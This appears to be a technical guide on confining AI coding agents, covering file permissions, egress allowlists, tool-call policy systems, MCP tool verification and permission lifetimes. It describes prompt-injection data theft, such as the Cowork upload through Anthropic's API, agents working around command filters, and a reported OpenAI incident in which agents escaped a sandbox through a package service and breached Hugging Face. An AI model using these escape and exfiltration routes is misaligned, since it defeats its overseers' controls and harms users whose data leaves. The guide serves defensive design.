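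Commey tested such protections with eight scripted attacks that left a file for a trusted program to run later. All eight succeeded against a command sandbox modelled on those in current products. ZTAC blocked three and held five for a person to review. Of the study's 74 attacks, 56 succeeded against the command sandbox and 2 against ZTAC, which held another 14 for review.

ZTAC also blocked some legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, while the ordinary sandbox completed them all. The failures occurred because ZTAC stops programs from starting other programs (which many build tools do), protects Python environment files, and blocks a common shortcut for saving changes in Git. Commey tested only one small Python project, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but few developers would accept that rate of failed workflows.

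No list of protected files can be complete, because a newly installed tool may run a file that nobody thought to include. As Commey points out, a developer who asks an agent to write tests will later run them, so somebody has to read the changes or run the code where it can do little harm.

### One project folder, file by file

A developer wants an agent to fix a rounding error in a program that prints invoices. The project contains source code, a secrets file with a database password, Git history, editor settings, and a `Makefile`, which lists the commands that build the program from its source code.

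| Files | Right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests | Read and write, with changes staged | The agent has to change them, and a mistake could overwrite good code |
| `.env`, the secrets file | None | A leak can't be undone, and the task doesn't need the real password |
| `Makefile` | Read-only | The agent needs it to build the program, but the developer's computer will run its commands |
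| `.git` | Read-only | It holds the history needed for recovery, and hooks that Git runs |
| Editor and agent settings | Read-only, with no approval possible | Programs outside the sandbox act on them |
| Finished program | Write inside the guest, never copied out | The developer can build it again from reviewed source code |

A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions* follows a similar pattern. It makes the project writable, keeps one folder of development settings read-only, and denies access to any file whose name ends in `.env`. With a mount, moving the secrets file out of the folder is even simpler, because then no link or misspelt rule can expose it. The tests can use a made-up password for a temporary database in the guest.

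Read-only access to the `Makefile` is debatable. In a project where the build changes every day, the developer might prefer the YoloFS permission that lets the agent read freely but requires it to ask before writing. Here the agent only has to correct some arithmetic, so a request to change the build would be a little suspicious.

Suppose the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to steal the password and add a command to the `Makefile`. The agent finds no secrets file and its write to the `Makefile` fails, but it could still put harmful code in the tests, which the developer will want to run. The developer should read the changes as plain text before opening the returned folder in an editor, and run the tests in the guest first.

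## What can leave through a service the agent is allowed to reach?

If an agent can read a file and open a network connection, the file's contents can leave the machine. Many tasks need a connection, for instance to download a software library or send finished code to a shared repository. The usual restriction is an egress allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. Egress is traffic that leaves a sandbox for the network.

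Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that network limits and file limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### How a request gets out

Anthropic describes how this works for shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox:

1. A command starts with no route to the network. On Linux it gets a private network environment with nothing connected to it. On macOS the operating system blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that forwards requests.
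2. The proxy runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox. Claude Code sets variables that tell programs to send their requests there.
3. The proxy compares the name of the requested host with its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user. In strict mode the proxy refuses without asking.
5. If the list allows the name, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, such as the one where cloud machines collect their credentials.

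A program that ignores the proxy has no other route to the network, so it can't reach any host, even those on the list. This is a problem for most database clients and for plain SSH. Anthropic suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, which removes both file and network protection for that command and gives it the user's full access.

By default, Claude Code refuses hosts that aren't on the list, but it allows them in the mode that skips permission prompts, unless the user has turned on strict mode or an administrator has locked the list.

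By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to get around this check and reach a host that isn't on the allowed list. A proxy that decrypts and inspects requests gives a stronger guarantee, but every password and document the agent sends passes through it in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

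Looking up a host's address can also leak data, because the lookup sends a message to other computers. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to name servers the organisation trusts and having a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that users can't override.

### Whatever the model intends

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that opened links to web pages with hidden instructions in their titles and summaries. The agent sent sensitive data from its session to an outside address in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the answer can look harmless even after the data has been sent. Domain allowlists and checks on redirects, where one address forwards a request to another, helped considerably more than defences in the prompt, which helped only a little.

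The agent used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, so 89% is probably too high for the strongest models. The comparison between defences should apply to other models too, since a proxy blocks a forbidden connection whichever model the agent uses.

A stronger model may not help when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The user had pasted in the prompt, so defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes detected nothing unusual. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same prompt would have done the same, and that only limits on files and outgoing requests would have stopped the credentials from leaving.

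The prompt was still a risk after the exercise. When staff shared it on Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read that chat. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The Cowork disclosure

An allowlist stops a theft like the one in February if the thief's address isn't on the list. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's API, the network service through which programs use Claude, because the product can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that a user's files could leave through that API.

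PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a document with hidden instructions caused Claude to upload a confidential file from the user's folder. The file went through Anthropic's API to the attacker's account. Cowork's proxy allowed the request because the API was a permitted destination, and the upload required no human approval.

The test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A similar attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injected instructions better. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Anthropic has also confirmed how the data left.

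Willison (2026) pointed out that Cowork's allowlist was there to help protect users from this kind of theft. Anthropic had also advised users to watch for suspicious actions, but to notice this one they would have had to expand the record of a command and recognise that the key in it wasn't theirs. That is a lot to expect of office workers, and the file would probably have been sent by the time they looked.

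Anthropic now prefers to think of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain gives the agent every function available through it. An agent allowed to contact Anthropic's API, for example, could also store files in any Anthropic account for which it had a key.

### Why the repair sits in the virtual machine

Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts requests to the Anthropic API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. If hidden instructions supply an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material, which could have opened another indirect route out.

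Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because a request with the attacker's key is valid and looks the same on the server as one from any other customer's program. The key is wrong only because the request came from somebody else's Cowork session, so the check has to happen where that origin is known.

This argument rules out putting the proxy on Anthropic's servers, but it doesn't clearly rule out putting it on the user's own computer. A proxy on the host that handled only this virtual machine's traffic could apparently also identify where each request came from. It would be harder to tamper with, because code that gained administrator rights in the guest would still be inside the virtual machine. Anthropic may have had practical reasons for its choice. Anyone who copies the design should make sure that traffic can't leave the guest without passing through the proxy.

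### Permitting a function instead of a domain

Anthropic had already used a narrower permission for Git. In the web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, the sandbox holds a limited credential that only a special proxy accepts. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch, then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The agent can save its work where the user intended, but it never holds a token that would let it write elsewhere.

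By contrast, an ordinary allowlist entry for `github.com` covers the whole site. Anthropic warns that allowing such broad domains can let data out. GitHub is a clear example because anybody can open an account and publish files there.

Operators can also buy tools for writing such rules. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy in the company's sandbox product that runs a small program for each host. The program can log, change or cancel every request, or add a secret to it without exposing the secret to the sandbox.

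| Permitted service | What the agent needs | What a plain domain entry also allows | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Replies from the model | Storing files in another customer's account | Accept only the session's own token |
| GitHub | Saving code to one branch | Publishing data in somebody else's repository | Check the repository and branch, and add the real token outside the sandbox |
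| Package service | Downloading libraries | Calling administrative functions, or using the service's own internet connection | Allow only downloads, and limit where the service can connect |

Somebody has to write these narrow rules and update them when the service changes. New code can also have flaws, and in Cowork the custom allowlist proxy was the part that failed. Narrow rules are probably worth the effort for the few services an agent uses every day. An operator may do better to leave rarely used services off the allowlist, or to allow each one only during the stage of the job that needs it.

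### When the service can reach more than the agent

A package service fetches software libraries from the internet and keeps copies for programs inside an organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through a package service that OpenAI allowed them to use, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the test environment had no direct internet access but the package service did. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes more generally that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can reach. People who write allowlists usually ask what data could leave through each entry. They also need to ask what the service can contact and what would happen if the agent controlled it.

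GitLab sets out four rules for such services. They apply equally to automated build systems and to tool servers on a network.

**Operators can block functions that clients never need.** A program that builds software only needs to download packages. It has no reason to call the package service's administrative functions, change its configuration or renew access tokens, so the operator can refuse those requests before they reach the service. This makes any flaw in those functions harder to exploit, even one that nobody knows about.

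This rule isn't enough on its own. On 6 July OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online, after removing shared credentials and blocking the token functions that agents had abused to gain administrator rights. The first few attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but within two days an agent had reached an outside website through the service.

The package service needs to contact the public registries it copies from and little else. If a firewall enforces that limit, an agent that takes over the service can reach those registries but not the whole internet. The firewall has to be separate from the service, because otherwise the agent could change its rules.

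OpenAI's main changes follow this approach. It is restricting outbound connections across its research computers to a small set of approved destinations and closing indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. Risky workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access. When a specific workflow needs web material, they can use a service that supplies cached copies. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through the same service, but only case by case.

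OpenAI has also put two independent layers of network control around risky workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of computers. Other controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own boundary. OpenAI describes several of these changes as still in progress, so it is too early to judge how well they work. Relying on cached copies also means that an agent can't use a library or web page that nobody has stored yet.

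Connections to a package service are normally short, downloads are small, and most requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administrative function.

OpenAI's timeline suggests that such alerts could have helped. An agent left the first confirmed file on the package service on 20 April, which should have looked odd on a service meant for downloads. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach outside hosts. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, 11 weeks after the first file and after the service had stopped working. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

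OpenAI is adding systems to detect intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. It also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI based that claim on its own review after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

Monitoring works less well on a service with many legitimate uses. The Cowork theft would have appeared in the logs as a successful, authorised upload to Anthropic's API. For such services, the operator has to check whose account a request uses before letting it through.

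**An internal service that the agent can reach should be protected as if it were exposed to the internet.** Untrusted code that an agent runs on a company's network can connect to internal services, which companies often protect less carefully than public ones because they assume only trusted colleagues can connect. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends that administrative functions always require a login and specific permission, instead of trusting a caller because of where it is on the network. It also recommends blocking private addresses and internal host names unless the work clearly needs them.

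This rule also covers installing updates promptly, but doing so wouldn't have prevented the July incident. GitLab says the agents found unpublished flaws, so there was no update to install. Limits on what the service can do and reach matter most in such cases, because they can remain in effect even when the service itself fails.

The model's instructions still matter. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This effect is much larger than the one Lan and colleagues found for defences in the prompt, perhaps because OpenAI's models were overreaching on their own rather than being misled by an attacker. OpenAI still recommends several independent controls for each security objective, because a group of agents can search for flaws quickly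 and share what it finds.

### Finding out what the list permits

An agent may be able to reach destinations that the operator did not put on the allowlist. GitLab says its sandbox for agents always permits four: the sandbox's local address, the host machine that runs the container, the customer's GitLab server, and the service that coordinates the agents. The agent could therefore reach an unprotected program on the host even if the project's allowlist is empty.

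GitLab recommends running a job in the sandbox that prints what it could contact. This finds wrong entries and missing rules, but Cowork's original list would have passed a test that checked only destinations. The tester should also open a second account on each permitted service and try to store a harmless file in that account from inside the sandbox. If the file arrives, an attacker could receive the user's files the same way.

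## How can an agent's tools be limited?

An allowlist limits which destinations an agent can contact, but not what its tools do on the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares those tools to the system calls that programs make to the kernel. A kernel enforces its rules whatever the user tries to do, and the paper argues that the software around a model should also enforce its rules, even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

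An operator can leave a tool out of the list the model receives, set rules for its arguments, or run it in its own sandbox. The operator can also limit which files and connections the agent can access, so the same restriction applies whichever tool the agent uses.

### Deleting a file under each kind of limit

Suppose an agent is tidying a project in `/work` for a user, Ana. It asks to delete an old log, `/work/tmp/old.log`, as Ana wants. Then it reads a web page with hidden instructions and asks to delete her tax return, `/home/ana/tax.pdf`.

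| Limit | The old log | The tax return | What could still delete the tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness offers no `delete_file` tool | Stays, so Ana has to delete it | Stays | Any other tool that can change files |
| A rule allows `delete_file` only inside `/work/tmp` | Deleted | The harness refuses | Another tool, or a flaw in `delete_file` |
| `delete_file` runs in a sandbox that contains only `/work` | Deleted | The tool can't reach it | Another tool with a looser sandbox |
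| The operating system lets the agent's programs change files only in `/work/tmp` | Deleted | The operating system refuses | A program outside the restriction, or a flaw in the kernel |

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out, which suits tools the task never needs. But an agent without `delete_file` can still destroy a document by emptying it with an editing tool. It may also be able to get another agent to use the missing tool. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a web search agent whose developer had hidden an instruction in its prompt. The search agent had no tool for doors, so it got a smart-lock agent on the same system to unlock the front door.

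An argument rule can separate the log from the tax return, but the harness has to work out the real path before applying it. For example, `/work/tmp/../../home/ana/tax.pdf` begins with the permitted folder but leads to the tax return. The rule also relies on `delete_file` doing what its name suggests. A sandbox around the tool would keep even a faulty or malicious version out of Ana's home folder, though it could still delete her source code in `/work`.

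Limits on the files themselves work even if no one predicted which tool the agent would use, but they need adjusting to the task. If the agent also has to correct the source code, Ana must give it write access to that code, and many sandboxes would then also let it delete the code.

### Why a shell defeats rules about tool names

A shell tool takes one argument, a line of text, and runs it as a program. A rule based only on the tool's name must therefore either allow everything a shell can do or block the tool entirely. The harness could refuse commands that contain forbidden words such as `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on Linux, but the agent can still delete files with the `find` program, a line of Python, or a build script that deletes files as one of its steps.

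An agent may get around a command filter without hostile intent, because a model that gets an error often tries another way. Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage include many cases in which command filters failed.

The operating system can check what a command does as it runs. However a command to delete a file is worded, the program it starts must eventually call the kernel to remove that file, and the kernel can deny the request.

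Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses both tool permissions and sandboxing. According to Zed's *Sandboxing* guide, permissions determine whether the agent may start an action, while sandboxing limits what the action can do once it is running. The guide describes permissions as of limited use when the agent tries to run a complicated script.

The code editor Zed sandboxes only the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages. The agent's other tools still rely on permissions. By default, a terminal command can write in the open project but not to its Git data, and it can't use the network. It also can't open Unix-domain sockets, which are local connections through which it might get a program such as the Docker daemon to act outside the sandbox. On macOS, the sandbox also blocks access to the clipboard. But commands can read most of the disk, so a command that can't delete a user's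 tax return may still be able to read it.

A sandbox allows whatever the user has approved. In Zed's example, an agent with write access to the whole home folder could add an attacker's key to the user's SSH settings. The agent can also leave something for an unsandboxed program to run. It can't change the project's Git data, but it can create a nested repository with its own Git settings, and a terminal prompt that displays Git status might then run a command from those settings. On Linux, if the sandboxing program is missing, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in its output.

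To avoid some of the risks of unrestricted commands, Pirch and colleagues propose replacing them with narrow tools for writing files, using the network and handling credentials. This should work well for an office agent that needs half a dozen operations, but it is harder for a coding agent. A coding agent writes its own tests, so even a `run_tests` tool lets it run any program it puts in a test.

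### Progent: rules over tool calls

When tools are narrow, rules about their arguments can be precise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call before it reaches the tool. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. Shi and colleagues give an example:

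1. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy model sees only this request and the list of tools, and it allows the agent to search for that one email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post there. Because this adds permissions, Progent asks for approval.
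3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The policy model restricts posting to that recipient, and Progent accepts the change automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

In step 4, the hidden instruction might also fool the policy model into proposing a rule that allows the email. Progent therefore doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether a change is safe. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

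$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

so that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. Progent uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to check this. A policy that removes ten permissions and adds one fails the check and needs approval.

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. This is useful, but an attacker may be able to choose how they shrink. Ji and colleagues describe a homeowner who asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker sends a message with a different ID. This attack worked on CaMeL, another defence, which had fixed the order of the tool calls but not the ID. Progent might also fail if its first policy allowed access for any ID. Restricting the rule to the attacker's ID would count as removing permissions, so Progent would accept the change automatically.

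Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which attackers hide instructions in the results that tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work. The same OpenAI model, gpt-4o, acted as the agent and wrote the policies. In the main tests, Progent approved every proposed expansion of those policies, to imitate a careless user.

Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks and 70.3% of the ASB attacks succeeded. With it, only 1.0% and 3.9% did, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone brought the rate down to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deciding what the task needed before the agent had read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer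 would not have had to step in often.

The tests also included a defence that removed whole tools the task didn't seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered more with legitimate work. If a task involves sending one email, that defence must either leave the email tool available for any recipient or remove it.

Models newer than gpt-4o resist more attacks without Progent. In AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it. Progent blocks a similar proportion of otherwise successful attacks as it does with gpt-4o, but an operator who uses a stronger model gains less in absolute terms.

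*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and warns that hostile tool results could cause a policy update to loosen them. The warning may concern an earlier version of Progent, since its Z3 check now detects any loosening. It still applies if the operator automatically approves every such change.

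Progent doesn't restrict what the agent writes in its replies or the choices it makes within its permissions, such as recommending an attacker's product over equally valid ones. It also relies on the user's request being honest. In Anthropic's exercise in February 2026, the user pasted in a prompt that asked for the theft, so a policy written from that prompt would probably have allowed it. When Progent blocks a call, its default message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. If one of those tools is a shell, the agent could use it to get around the block.

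### Rules about what the agent has already read

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent on the idea that a tool call's safety depends on where the agent's information came from. They call it a mandatory access control framework. In operating systems, mandatory access control means access rules that an administrator sets and ordinary programs can't change.

In SEAgent, each tool has five labels. They record whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; whether its output is trustworthy; and whether its output is personal. While the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths.

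One of SEAgent's rules blocks a write or execution of moderate or high sensitivity if information from an untrusted external tool could have led to it. If Ana's agent used SEAgent and its `delete_file` tool were labeled high-sensitivity, the agent could delete files until it opened a web page from an untrusted source. After that, it couldn't delete the tax return or the old log. The rule would probably stop the attack on the front door, and it would also stop the daughter from getting access.

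The graph can show how information moves from one agent to another. In the smart-lock case, it contains a path from an unverified search agent to the tool that unlocks the door, and a rule against such paths blocks the call. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this only on that case because they found no large benchmark for attacks between agents.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions, between 7% and 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack. On AgentDojo, 39% succeeded. With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on either benchmark. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second.

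Restrictions on an agent's tools should be judged by how much ordinary work they block as well as by how many attacks they stop. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools, and it raised two false alarms. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would let through attacks the rule was meant to block.

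SEAgent also clears the agent's context after each request and uses a separate memory module to restore the relevant parts. In a test with this module, the agent made 68% of tool calls correctly, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, the figure was 50%, compared with 74%.

These tests don't show how well SEAgent would handle a job like Alice's email, where the user wants the agent to act on instructions from outside. If the operator labels incoming email as untrusted, the rule could block actions the user asked for, but if the operator labels it as trusted, any instructions hidden in it are trusted too.

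SEAgent assumes that tools are trustworthy, that their labels are right and that the labels don't need to change while the agent runs. In the tests, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids, the opposite of Progent's default, so a missing rule leaves a channel open. For example, one of its rules against data theft names only `send_email`, so it doesn't cover a tool that posts the same data to a website. An operator could write a broader rule using the labels.

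A shell also works poorly with this approach. Because it can read, write and execute anything, it needs the most sensitive label, so a coding agent would lose its shell as soon as it read an untrusted web page.

### Sandlock: confining the process

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lets agents use shells but restricts the processes those shells start. The tool, released as open source in 2026, runs each command in its own sandbox using ordinary Linux features. It needs no administrator rights, container image or virtual machine.

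1. Sandlock creates a new process and holds it before the agent's command starts.
2. It applies Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files and network ports a process can use. The kernel enforces these limits from then on.
3. It adds a seccomp filter, which refuses some system calls outright and sends certain others to a supervisor outside the sandbox.
4. The command starts. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on details nobody knew beforehand, such as the address a program wants to contact.

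In step 4, a program can change its request after the supervisor has checked it. For a network connection, the supervisor therefore copies the requested address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Before inspecting a command's arguments, the supervisor freezes every process that could alter them. If it can't, Sandlock refuses the command.

The supervisor can also react to events. In one example from Wang and Zheng, it flags any command that mentions `curl`, a program for transferring data, but still lets the command run. They stress that a match is only a signal, since hostile code can rename the program or transfer data without it. In that example, a separate instruction contains the process by removing its network access. Text matching can still help the supervisor detect that a job has moved from installing libraries to running tests and tighten the limits, though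 a determined attacker could avoid triggering it.

Different stages of one job can have different limits. One stage can read a private file and pass the text to another stage that can't open the file's folder. An operator could also let one stage read web pages without access to private files, and let another read those files without network access. Sandlock doesn't inspect the text that passes between stages, so it can still contain hidden instructions. The operator also has to choose sensibly what each stage can access.

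Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including reading a file outside the permitted folders, contacting a host that wasn't on the list and starting too many processes. All ten gave the right result, which shows that the rules work against straightforward attempts but not how Sandlock would hold up against an expert trying to escape.

Sandlock's clearest advantage is speed. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, while Docker took about 44 times as long to run the same short command. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so Docker's delay would be noticeable if each command ran in a fresh container. A database server ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a small exchange took about 35 microseconds longer, which is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model.

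Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later. Its security depends on the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's harness being sound. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead when hostile customers share a computer, because a kernel flaw could defeat Sandlock.

If Ana lets the agent write in `/work`, Sandlock cannot distinguish an unwanted deletion there from a useful one because it has no information about her purpose, although it can hold all changes back until a program or a person accepts them. The kernel also cannot distinguish an email to the wrong person from any other encrypted connection to the mail server, but Progent can compare the recipient with the task. An agent with a shell and an email tool would therefore benefit from both Sandlock and Progent.

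### When a tool's description is wrong

Rules on tool calls depend on each tool doing what its description says, and the model uses the same description to choose between tools. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`, which is described as writing content to a file but also sends a usage report over the network, including the size of what it wrote. Nothing in the description would lead the model to avoid the tool, and a rule that checks the file path would allow the call.

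Descriptions can be deliberately misleading too. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, and that an agent can't distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. In tests on ASB, Shi and colleagues found that most of Progent's remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. They doubted that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which ones to trust.

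Adam and colleagues propose checking the tool's code instead. An analysis program reads the code without running it and lists everything the tool might do, such as writing a file or using the network. For `write_file`, the list would include the undisclosed network connection. A program on the user's side then compares the list with the user's policy before each call.

This analysis can't determine which path the agent will supply, so it reports that `write_file` might write anywhere. A strict policy would then reject the tool even for harmless requests. The developer therefore puts a small sandbox around the operation inside the tool, and the user's program sends limits for that sandbox with each call. A second analysis checks that the developer hasn't left an operation unprotected or altered the limits.

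Adam and colleagues tried this on a real MCP server with three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a problematic version. In the problematic versions, the agent saved a key in the wrong folder, a tool sent usage data about confidential code, or the agent copied a file with a secret key into a project and then published the project. They recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's smaller models and replayed them under each kind of protection.

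| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Problematic versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox did badly because the right limits changed from call to call. Publishing a project is fine unless it contains a secret key, so a fixed rule must either allow the leak or forbid all publishing. However, the experiment had only six cases, and each came with a suitable policy that already accounted for the secret. It shows that the system can enforce a good policy on these tools, but not that a person or a model would write one.

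The method also makes more work for tool developers, who have to change their code. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, but many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, where this kind of analysis is harder and would probably reject more legitimate calls. The analysis also can't examine what happens inside shell commands, so the prototype restricts those while they run.

### Local and remote tool servers

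A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, so an operator can inspect its code, or at least test what it does. The operator can also pin the server by recording its exact version and a checksum of its files, then refusing to start anything that doesn't match. Each update then needs the operator's approval before it can run.

Pinning protects the server's files but not everything that determines which program runs. Pirch and colleagues warn that a malicious skill (an add-on that gives an agent instructions and sometimes programs) could replace a helper script or change where the system looks for programs, so that a request for a trusted tool starts a different one. They recommend locking the list of tools so the agent can't change it, and recording where each tool came from. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper for running the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, restricts file access and hides credentials,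 but Pirch and colleagues say it still lets someone add tools or redirect trusted ones.

A local server also needs its own sandbox, because the agent's may not cover it. IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, sandboxes tools that it runs directly but not tools that it calls through an MCP server. When Progent runs as a proxy, it checks calls to MCP servers but not calls to the agent's built-in tools. Wang and Zheng suggest that a server could run each tool call in a separate Sandlock process, so that a calendar-reading tool could not access the files that another tool needs.

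A remote server is harder to verify because its operator can change the code without changing anything on the user's machine. A harness could save the tool descriptions when the user approves the server and stop if they change. This would not detect a change in what a tool does if its description stayed the same.

Adam and colleagues would require attestation, in which special hardware on the server proves which program it is running. The user's side could then confirm that this is the program the analysis examined. Attestation works only if the server's operator cooperates, and the method doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the server's hardware or operating system.

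Even without attestation, the user can control what a remote server receives, because the server can't open files on the user's machine by itself and receives only what the agent sends. For example, if the server translates documents, the harness can let the agent send it text from one folder and block everything else. The operator should assume that the server may keep anything it receives, regardless of what its description says.

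## What changes when an agent needs different tools at different moments?

An agent chooses its next tool after seeing what the last one returned, so neither the user nor the agent can write a complete list of tools at the start. This makes it hard to apply the advice to switch off whatever nobody uses, which depends on an administrator knowing beforehand what a machine will use and on those needs staying the same. Both conditions mostly hold for a server that runs one database.

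Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. A developer writes an app for a fixed set of purposes and picks permissions to match, and anyone can analyse the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has only a request in plain language. If a user asks it to comment on one GitLab issue (a bug report or a piece of planned work), it needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs to write. It may also find that the issue depends on a second one and have good reason to read both. Clearing the agent's context and working out new permissions for every request would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

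### How long a permission lasts

A grant is permission to use one channel or tool. It has a scope (what it covers) and a lifetime (how long it lasts). Allowing an agent to save code to one branch instead of all of GitHub narrows the scope. A grant can last for a session (until the user closes the agent), a task, one stage of a task (such as installing libraries), or a single call.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to update a program that prints payslips. It needs to read project files in all 40 steps, write to them in 30, download packages in 6, and copy finished work to a folder on the host in 2. One "channel-step" is one channel open for one step.

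If the user opens all four channels for the whole 40-step session, the job has 4 × 40 = 160 channel-steps. Opening each channel only when the agent needs it reduces the total to 40 + 30 + 6 + 2 = 78.

Session grants give the agent both readable files and network access to send them out during all 40 steps, while exact grants do so during 6. The total doesn't show this overlap.

If the work falls into clear stages, stage grants come close to opening a channel only for the steps that need it. Suppose the agent sets up in steps 1–8, edits in steps 9–38 and exports in steps 39–40, and downloads files only in steps 3–8. A grant for the setup stage then opens the download channel for 8 steps instead of 6.

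| Lifetime | Channel-steps | Steps with both readable files and network access | Grants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session or task | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| Stage | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Single call | 78 | 6 | 78 |

Session and task grants look the same here because the example stops at step 40. If the user starts another job in the same session, session grants leave all four channels open for that job too.

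Stage grants give nearly all the benefit of single-call grants with a twentieth of the decisions. That matters if a person makes those decisions, because people tire of approving requests. But if the agent finds at step 25 that it needs another library, the job stops unless a person or program reopens the download channel.

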